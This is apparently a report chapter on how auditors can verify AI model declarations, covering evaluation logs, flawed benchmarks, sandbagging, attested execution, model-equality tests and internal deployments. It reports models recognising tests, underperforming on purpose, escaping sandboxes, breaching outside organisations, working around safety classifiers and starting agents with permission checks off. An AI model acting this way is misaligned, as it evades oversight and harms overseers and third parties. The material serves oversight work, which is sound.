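The testing software fills in an Inspect log during the run, so nobody has to remember the settings afterwards. The log can also show the exact model version when the tester gave only a general name. In one of Batzner and colleagues' examples, the tester requested "gpt-4o-mini", and the log recorded the dated version that produced the answers. But a developer could edit a log before handing it over, so an auditor would want it signed.

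*Every Eval Ever* accepts Inspect logs, the output of two other harnesses, leaderboards and figures from research papers. It requires few fields so that it can accept all these sources and preserve old results that a stricter schema would exclude. For example, a record is valid without a token budget or number of attempts.

The database compiled by Batzner and colleagues covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the platform that ran the model is unknown or unreported for 98% of the entries. This figure mostly reflects research papers, which supplied about 70% of the data. When the researchers gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, the platform was still recorded only 27% of the time, and the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) only 23%. For new declarations, a regulator could keep the same schema but make these fields compulsory.

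STREAM asks for the most context. Its 28 criteria include the threat a test is relevant to, the performance of human experts, and the scores that would show a dangerous ability is present or absent. It also sensibly allows a developer to leave out hazardous details if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

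Developers address the STREAM criteria in prose, though, and a person has to grade each one as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. An auditor could get most of the benefit of all three by attaching a signed Inspect log to an *Every Eval Ever* record and adding STREAM's score thresholds as extra fields. Inspect and *Every Eval Ever* identify models by name, so both formats would also need a field for the weights hash.

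### Why a stored score ages

A complete and accurate record can become misleading when people learn more about the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each one, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Developers routinely reported scores on the benchmark until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that they stop.

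OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). One hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

Other errors raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each model could reproduce parts of the official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

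OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, while human engineers found 249. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Unsolvable is a narrower category than broken, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

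The leading models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so the models must have passed many of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

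An auditor can't correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors affect models differently. Suppose two models each solved 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If the first passed 20 of the 82 flawed problems, it solved 380 of the 418 sound ones, or 91%. If the second passed 60 of the flawed problems, it solved 340 sound ones, or 81%.

The auditor needs the result for each problem to make this calculation. *Every Eval Ever* allows for this with a second file of individual answers, which the main record identifies by a checksum. Publishing the answers would make it easier for later models to learn them, so a developer might prefer to file them confidentially. With a public list of flawed benchmark versions, audit software could also flag every declaration that relies on one, just as it flags programs that contain a faulty library.

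### Why a low score is weaker evidence

When a model solves a problem and a check rules out cheating and memorization, the auditor knows that the model can solve such a problem at least sometimes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have done enough to bring it out (weak elicitation).

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from a high score, but ARC Prize later found the same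 kind of effect with GPT-6 Astra.

For dangerous abilities, the incentive is reversed. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a biological weapons test, and can get one without falsifying anything if it doesn't try a better harness. It can also test a version that refuses dangerous questions. The low score then measures the refusals and may not hold once users find a way around them. This is why STREAM calls for reports to state which safeguards were active. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably with fewer such restrictions.

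A model may also underperform on purpose, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a problem for audits. A developer could train it to give wrong answers on certain subjects, or the model might give worse answers because it recognises that it is being tested.

Crude attempts to underperform on purpose are easy to catch. On a hundred questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers and would produce a score of 10 or lower less than once in a thousand tests. A model that scores so badly probably knows which answers to avoid. But a model that aimed for 40 would just look mediocre. A tester with access to the weights could fine-tune the model on a few similar problems and see whether the score jumps, although a jump might also mean that the model had learned something new.

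### What "cannot do X" has to include

Suppose the example developer wants to declare that its model can't give expert advice on laboratory problems. A true-or-false field would be little better than the statement "The assistant is safe for customer use". The claim needs a test that the model could have passed, and evidence that the tester gave it a fair chance to pass.

McCaslin and colleagues describe a threshold that a declaration could use. In their invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert ability in laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60%, and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to manage the laboratory work. A score above 60% would mean only that more tests are needed.

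The whole confidence interval should lie below the threshold. If the example model answered 24 of 48 questions correctly, it would score 50%, but the interval would run from about 36% to 64%, so the developer couldn't rule out a true score above the 60% threshold. With 200 correct answers out of 400, the interval would be 45% to 55%, and the developer could rule out a true score above 60%.

Beyond the fields in the minimal record, the declaration should therefore include:

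- the threshold, the reason for it, and proof that the developer set it before the test, such as a published hash
- the harnesses, tools and prompts that the tester tried, including those that gave lower scores
- scores at several token budgets, so that an auditor can see whether the score was still rising at the largest one
- the safeguards that were active, with at least one result from a version without them
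- any checks for deliberate failure, and what they found
- the changes that would make the claim lapse, such as fine-tuning or a new tool.

The last item matters because a small amount of extra training can raise a model's score a lot. If the software firm fine-tuned the example weights, the new file would have a different hash, and audit software could automatically stop applying the claim to it. But connecting the model to a new tool, such as a database of laboratory protocols, wouldn't change the hash, so the old claim would still appear to apply unless the record listed the tools used in the test.

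Even a full record shows only that the model scored below 60% on this test, with these tools and this much effort. Concluding that the model cannot do the task is a judgement, and the auditor should be able to see who made it.

### Proving that a test took place

The auditor still has to trust that the tester ran the test and reported the score correctly. The auditor could check this by repeating the test, but the developer may refuse to share the weights, and the tester may want to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train on them.

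Schnabl and colleagues address both concerns with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can sign a report of the code it ran. The developer sends the TEE encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it encrypted questions and test code. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the weights, questions and test code. Neither side sees the other's files.

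The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Memory limits required compressing the weights to 4 bits. The table compares the prototype with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without a trusted execution environment (TEE).

| | TEE on ordinary processor | Graphics processor, no TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
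| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |

The attested run therefore cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 compares the two kinds of processor without the cost of the TEE. A 10-million-token test would cost $580 instead of $12. A regulator could afford that, but the test would take one such machine 63 days instead of 14 hours.

Compression also means that a score may not apply to the original model. The TEE can certify that the 4-bit file came from the original, which solves the problem of matching the hashes. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while Schnabl and colleagues give both 54.6% and 58.9% for the uncompressed one. An attested score for a compressed copy could therefore understate the original's by several points, and underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it.

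Graphics processors with TEEs should reduce these problems. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold, but note that such TEEs couldn't yet span several chips. The example model takes up 140 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the developer would have to compress this model too.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust Amazon or a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that proves each answer came from weights with a stated hash, then combines these proofs into one for the overall score. It works well for very small models, taking 3.1 seconds per proof for an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters.

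Proofs for language models were much harder to produce. For a model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single output token took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key, though the recipient could check the proof in under three seconds. Proving a one-token answer to each MMLU question at that rate would take a single machine 452 days. The example model is 280,000 times as large as the one tested.

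Later systems are faster. zkLLM reported an upper limit of 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, all of MMLU would take up to 146 days and a random sample of 500 questions about five days, though many machines could share the work. This might be practical for an occasional audit with short answers, but hardly for a test in which a model works for hours and produces millions of tokens.

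Both methods prove only that certain weights got a certain score from certain test code. The test code could be poor, or the developer could have trained the model on the test questions. The developer could also run the test with ten different prompts and publish only the result it preferred. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to record every run in a public log when it starts.

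South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. Keeping the questions secret makes the evaluation's quality harder to judge. Secrecy protects a benchmark from the memorisation that undermined SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's engineers could find that benchmark's faulty tests only because they could read them. Before a secret benchmark is loaded into a TEE, the regulator would need to have independent experts review the questions and sign a statement about the benchmark, identified by its hash.

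## Matching a declaration to the running system

A test score, even one with a hardware attestation, applies to the weights and software that the tester ran, which may differ from what the shop's servers are using to answer customers today. To connect the score to the running service, an auditor needs a record of how the weights were deployed, who can use the service, and for what purposes.

### From weights to users

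Suppose the shop runs the example weights twice, once for its customers and once for its own staff. The auditor's map has four levels:

```
weights 9f2c…e41b
│
├─ served version: 16-bit, server build 41
│  └─ system: customer assistant
│     │  abuse filter; order lookup, help-page search; no internet
│     └─ users: any customer, who can see only their own orders
│
└─ served version: rounded to 8-bit on loading, server build 38
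   └─ system: staff assistant
      │  no filter; order lookup, refunds, web search; internet
      └─ users: 40 employees, who can refund up to $200 per order
```

A served version is a set of weights loaded by a particular build of the server software at a particular precision. Some server software can round 16-bit weights to 8 bits while loading them. The file on disk still matches the declared hash, but the chips compute with different numbers.

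Both branches start from the same hash, but only the staff assistant can pay out money or read web pages. If researchers found that hidden instructions on a web page could take over the model, the auditor could follow the map down to see which assistant was exposed. If a wrong refund turned up in the accounts, the auditor could trace it back up from the employee through the system and the server build to the weights.

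Each link needs its own evidence. The server can hash the weights as it loads them and log the hash along with their numerical precision. A hash of the system prompt, tool list and filter settings identifies the system, and the shop's access-control list shows who may use it. Every entry also needs a start and end time, because an auditor investigating a refund from March needs the configuration in use at the time.

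Several models can also share one service name. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the service routed certain requests about cyber security, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A tester who sent dangerous biology questions to Fable 5 might therefore have measured Opus 4.8. For a service like this, the declaration should list every model that can answer and the rule for choosing between them, and the log should record which model wrote each reply.

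### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. At least three products use those weights:

| Product | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | the general public | block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cyber security |
| Mythos 5.1 | vetted people and organisations | relaxed in some of those fields |
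| Claude Security | all Claude Enterprise customers | runs on Mythos 5.1, but only to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes |

The weights hash would be the same for all three. An auditor who matched test results to products by hash alone would treat a refusal by Fable 5.1 as evidence about Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos 5.1 might answer the same question. The auditor should test Mythos 5.1 to learn what the weights can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public can get from them. Anthropic roughly follows this rule and notes in each section which configuration it tested. But it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. A list of active filters would have shown which description was correct.

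When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt also improved how the model handled harmful requests. A business that built on the same model without those instructions would presumably get less careful behaviour.

### The settings an operator can change

The intervals in this table are rough estimates for a service like the shop's.

| Setting | Possible effect of a change | How often it might change |
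|---|---|---|
| Weights | any behaviour | every few months |
| Numerical precision | slightly different answers, sometimes worse ones | with each server update, or within minutes under heavy load |
| System prompt | tone, refusals, what the assistant reveals | weekly |
| Tools and permissions | what the assistant can do outside the chat | monthly |
| Filters | which requests reach the model | weekly, or at once after an attack |
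| Memory | answers that depend on earlier conversations | with every conversation |
| Network access | which data can enter or leave | rarely on purpose, but in seconds by mistake |

Companies that run models for others have commercial reasons to change parts of a declared system without notice. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) mentions lower precision, altered weights, edited system prompts, and compression of the intermediate results a model stores during a conversation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds shortened conversations, a lower limit on reasoning, and the reuse of old answers for similar requests. A customer who sees only the output text would rarely notice these changes.

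A declaration that the shop renews once a year might be enough for the weights, but the system prompt it records could be out of date within a week. For settings that change this often, the shop could publish a hash of each new version in a log and keep the text for the auditor. Memory changes too often even for this, so the declaration should instead give the rules for what the assistant stores, how long it stores it, and whose conversations it can draw on.

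### Compressed copies of signed weights

Compressing weights to 4 bits is less predictable than rounding them from 32 bits to 16. The software searches for the scale that best fits each small block of weights, and tiny rounding differences between computers can change the scale it picks.

Many people run a copy of a model that someone other than its developer compressed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. Two had no model file. None of the other 198 recorded the compiler and settings used to build the compression software, so the recorded information alone was never enough to re-create a file exactly. GGUF has no field for these details.

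The files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories whose publishers had disclosed the other inputs, and at first matched none of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor.

If the shop switched to a 4-bit copy from a third party, that party's signature wouldn't show that the copy was made from the developer's weights. The declaration should therefore record the compression software's version, settings and build environment, and include any calibration file, so that an auditor with the original weights can repeat the compression.

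### Agent cards and tool descriptions

Two kinds of machine-readable description already exist for running systems, though their designers wrote them for other software rather than for auditors. One is the agent card, part of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 to let one company's agent find and call another's. Each agent publishes a card, a JSON file with its name, provider, version, address, skills and login method. The skills are mostly free text, such as "answers questions about orders". The standard fields don't include the agent's model or system prompt, so its provider could replace the model without changing the card.

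The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools. An MCP server sends a description of each tool it offers. For the staff assistant's refund tool, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds an order to the customer's card",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "orderId": { "type": "string" },
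      "amount": { "type": "number", "maximum": 200 }
    },
    "required": ["orderId", "amount"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true
  }
}
```

This is more useful to an auditor than most of an agent card because the auditor can test parts of it, for example by requesting a refund of $201 on a test order and checking whether the server rejects it. The two hints indicate that the tool changes something and that the change may be hard to undo. But whoever runs the server writes the hints, and under MCP's specification, other software should not rely on them unless they come from a trusted server.

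A server can also add or remove tools while running. An auditor who wants to know what the staff assistant could do in March needs a dated copy of the tool list and the permissions the shop gave the assistant, since the shop may not have allowed it to use every tool.

### Declared and observed behaviour

A list of permitted actions doesn't show what an agent has done. The planned version 2.0 of CycloneDX keeps the two apart. OWASP CycloneDX explains that the declared behaviour of an agent covers what it may do, which tools it may call and where it needs a person's approval, while the observed behaviour records what the delivered system does. For the staff assistant, an auditor might compare:

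| | Declared | Observed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | up to $200 | 1,312 refunds, the largest $180 |
| Human approval | for refunds above $50 | missing for 9 of 204 such refunds |
| Tools | order lookup, refunds, web search | the same three, and one call to an email tool |

Software could find the nine refunds and the email without anyone reading the logs. The comparison is less useful for confirming that the assistant can't do something. If the logs contain no refund over $200, the assistant may have been unable to issue one, or nobody may have asked for one.

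It also matters who keeps the record. OWASP CycloneDX expects that agents could write it themselves as they finish their work, for a test suite or an independent assessor to verify. That is convenient, but an agent that bypassed an approval step might omit it from the record. The payment system's log of refunds would be better evidence, because the assistant can't edit it.

### Statistical tests of which model is answering

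An outsider who can only send messages to a service can still test whether it runs the declared model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare its replies with those of a trusted copy. In their basic version, the auditor:

1. picks 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia
2. collects about ten replies to each from the service and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings
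3. takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token
4. compares the similarity within each set of replies with the similarity between the sets
5. shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time.

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two replies from the service, but a reply from the trusted copy and one from the service match at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources behave differently.

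With 250 replies from each side, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression and watermarking. It could also detect fine-tuning on a thousand examples more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter 1% limit and ten repetitions. Eleven endpoints, from five of the nine companies, failed. All four of Perplexity's failed, and one differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The results show that departures from the published weights were common when hardly anyone was checking, but they are too old to show how these companies run their models now.

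Newer tests are even cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tell models apart by asking them to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, distinguished nearly all pairs among 16 current models. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $1 for a reusable set of 5,000 reference replies.

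Resellers are an obvious group to check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from the official model on two benchmarks.

### What these tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat this kind of test. The test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below the median that Gao and colleagues found across all changes. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider used the 8-bit copy for only a fifth of requests. Ordinary benchmarks helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

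Failing a test doesn't prove fraud either. At the 5% limit, about 50 of every 1,000 honest services would fail by chance. Miao and colleagues also found that changing a setting can cause a failure even when the model is the same, and that the test can't identify the cause.

This weakness can be an advantage when auditing the shop's assistant. If the auditor compared the assistant with the bare model, the system prompt alone would probably make it fail the comparison. The auditor could instead compare it with the weights running with the declared prompt, filter and tools. A failure would then suggest that some part of the running configuration differed from the declaration, which is what the auditor wants to know, even if finding the difference takes more work.

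### Recomputing sampled replies

An auditor who has the weights can check individual replies. Repeating a request isn't enough, because the rounding differences that affect repeated training runs also affect replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it always picked the most probable token. Tighter control can prevent this. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs that matched exactly on identical H100 chips, but small differences remained between H100s and older A100s.

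Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, tolerates such differences. After every 32 tokens, the provider's software saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. Rounding affects the largest values least. The auditor later runs the finished reply through the declared model, recalculates the values and checks that they are close enough to the saved ones. At 320 tokens per reply, the shop would store about 258 megabytes for 100,000 replies.

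Checking a reply is faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers, puts it at up to a hundred times.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found its single threshold too coarse to detect small changes such as compression. They also point out that a provider could produce the text another way, run it through the real model once, and save valid values.

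Their own method closes this gap by using the random numbers behind each choice of token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the auditor knows the seed that determines the noise, the server has almost no freedom in which token it outputs. In their tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and the method could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting that only the stored conversation had been compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

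Checking a declaration against the running system could also help honest companies. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. A declaration of that service would have been unintentionally wrong.

Checking a random sample of replies reduces the auditor's work. If the shop secretly sent 5% of its requests to a cheaper model, 100 replies chosen at random would include at least one from that model 99.4% of the time. The shop would have to commit to its logs before learning which replies the auditor had picked. The auditor would also need the weights, the system prompt, the seeds and the customers' messages, so this method suits a regulator or a contracted auditor, not the customers.

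### Proofs for closed models

A customer of a closed model has none of those things. Song proposes that the provider publish a single commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. After each reply, the provider would prove that randomly chosen pieces of the computation match the commitment, without revealing those pieces. The proof would cover the model that actually runs, whereas earlier zero-knowledge proofs cover a simplified integer version of it.

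At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every reply and still pass the check. Lowering the share that could be skipped to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would require about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also warns that when a method checks only part of a computation, the rest can still be invalid.

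Song reports that generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor and checking it took about ten milliseconds. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, so it needs outside review before an auditor relies on it.

### Attested servers and public software logs

Serving a model from a trusted execution environment is closer to everyday use. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, and a customer would hardly notice either change.

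The signed report from such a server is useful only to someone who knows which software hash to expect. Apple deals with this in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), its design for servers that handle AI requests too large for a phone. Apple records the hash of every production software image in a public log, much as Sigstore does with signatures, and publishes the images for researchers to examine. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers that can prove they run an image in the log.

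Apple therefore can't quietly give one user a server with different software. It would have to list the altered image in the log, where researchers could find it, or the user's device would refuse to send the data. But researchers could still overlook a flaw in a published image.

The shop could do something similar with a log entry for each combination of server software, weights, system prompt and filter. Each entry would have to include everything that affects the answers. If the server loaded its system prompt from a database after starting, the prompt could change while the signed report stayed the same. Tools are harder to cover, because the order database and the payment system run on other machines. Song also notes that this approach doesn't work on some AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

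### Test environments that were not isolated

An operator can also be wrong about its own configuration. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber security evaluations, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The testers thought the environments were isolated, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

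If the declaration for one of these tests had included the entry "network access: none", it would have passed a schema check, carried a valid signature and matched what the testers believed. A hardware attestation of the model's server might not have revealed the error either, because the fault could have been in a firewall or router elsewhere.

Evidence that an environment is isolated has to come from trying to connect to the outside from within it. Before each run, a small program inside the environment could try to open a web page, look up an address and download a package from a server the testers control. The run would start only if every attempt failed, and the declaration would list the routes tried and the time. This test finds ordinary mistakes, but not routes that nobody thought to try.

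A capable model may also escape a correctly configured environment. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted space where it ran, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. To catch such cases, testers also need to record network traffic and file access during the run. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing uncertainty created by the incidents in cyber security evaluations.

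### Deployments inside the developer's company

Most of these checks depend on a service that outsiders can reach, but developers also use their models internally, often before release and sometimes with wider permissions than any customer has. The example developer could let its model write code, start training runs and read internal documents for months before the shop received a copy. During that time, outsiders couldn't send the model test questions, and customers wouldn't notice if it changed.

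The public learns about such use mainly from the developers. Anthropic monitored internal use and found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started further agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic says these made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

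A reader can't turn that percentage into a number of incidents without knowing how many completions Anthropic monitored. If it monitored 10 million a day, 0.01% would be 1,000 incidents, and if it monitored 100,000, it would be 10. A declaration of internal use should therefore give the number of incidents, the number of completions monitored, the share of activity that the company doesn't monitor, and the same map from weights to users as for a public service. An internal agent's permissions matter most, because it may be able to change the company's code or the logs that an auditor would read.

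Finding an undeclared internal deployment from outside would be very hard. The example model uses about 140 billion FLOP to generate a token, so generating a billion tokens a day would occupy only about 16 H100s at 10% utilisation, far too few to notice in the electricity use of a data centre with thousands of chips. An auditor would have to work inside the company, with access to its list of running servers, its account permissions and its payments for computing, and choose for itself which machines to examine.

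## Which properties of a learned system a field can hold

Knowing exactly which model and tools the shop runs doesn't tell an auditor whether the last row of its declaration, "The assistant is safe for customer use," is true. Suppose the auditor asks for something more specific, and the shop writes two new entries: "The assistant never reveals one customer's data to another" and "The assistant does not try to deceive customers." Both are clearer than the original, but the auditor can't confirm either one the way they can confirm a file by matching its hash.

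The table sorts entries from the example into five classes, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Class of property | Entry in the example | Can the shop or developer state it precisely? | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the files | hash 9f2c…e41b; 70 billion parameters | yes | yes, within minutes, given the files |
| Facts about how the developer made them | 15 trillion tokens; 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | yes, once a rule says what counts | partly, from training records and hardware |
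| Behaviour measured under stated conditions | MMLU, 0.80 | yes, if the entry includes the conditions | yes, by repeating the test |
| Claims about all inputs | never reveals one customer's data to another | sometimes | one failure disproves it, but a proof is possible only for small networks and ordinary software |
| Claims about goals or dispositions | does not try to deceive customers | not in any agreed way | only indirectly |

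A small change of wording can move a claim from one class to another. "The assistant revealed no customer's data in 10,000 test conversations" is a measurement that an auditor can repeat. "The assistant never reveals customer data" covers every possible conversation, including those no tester has thought of. A schema could accept only the measured version, which would stop the shop from claiming more than it knows, but the reader would then have to work out what the measurement implies.

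### What 10,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose each of the 10,000 conversations is an independent attempt to get another customer's address, and the assistant never gives one away. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

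The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, so the same shortcut works for any large number of tests. With a failure rate above 3 in 10,000, the tests would probably have produced at least one failure, so the auditor can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. Lower rates remain possible, so if the assistant has a million conversations of this kind a day, it could still leak data in up to 300 of them.

Lowering the upper bound to one leak a day would take about 3 million tests without a failure. If one of the original 10,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 in 10,000. No number of tests brings the bound to zero, so testing cannot establish that a system never leaks.

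A useful field would hold the number of tests, the number of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, and a description of how the testers chose the conversations. The description matters because the calculation of the bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

### Why the real failure rate can be higher

Testers often write a few hundred prompts and have software reword them. If the 10,000 conversations are rewordings of 100 questions, and the assistant handles every version of a question the same way, the auditor has only 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 leaks a day.

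Attackers also choose their messages deliberately. Someone who finds a wording that works can use it a thousand times or post it online, so a failure that ordinary customers would trigger once in a million conversations could quickly become common.

Another problem is that a model may behave better in a test if it can tell the test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the output was more likely to help a user or to be scored by an evaluator. They used the answers to calculate the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

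The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each company's closed family scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and their successors may well score higher.

These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted or act on. The real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any company's own traffic, and 11.25% of the variation in the models' answers depended on which model had written the transcript. The study also didn't test whether models were hiding their ability by answering wrongly on purpose. But some models raise the subject unprompted. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, which found Claude 3.7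 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.

The shop's result could be much weaker if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and is careful in all of those. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it treats real customers, so the upper bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 leaks a day. The auditor doesn't know which tests the model recognised, or how many.

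Li and colleagues recommend reporting a model's recognition score alongside its test results, and a declaration could easily include a field for it. Using real conversations would avoid the problem. If the auditor drew 10,000 at random from last month's logs and found no leak, the bound of 3 in 10,000 would hold for that month's conversations, whatever the model can recognise. But someone would have to read customers' messages and spot every leak. The result also might not apply to next month, when the shop may have a new system prompt and attackers may try new methods.

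### Proving a claim for every input

Formal verification tries to cover all inputs with a mathematical proof instead of sampling them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in terms of a network *f*, a set of allowed inputs *X* and a property *ψ*. The verifier has to decide whether

*ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*.

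A verifier searches for a counterexample, an allowed input for which the property fails. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the property holds.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 45 small networks that tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One was that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. A claim like this suits a declaration because distance, speed and direction are numbers and the network has only a handful of possible answers.

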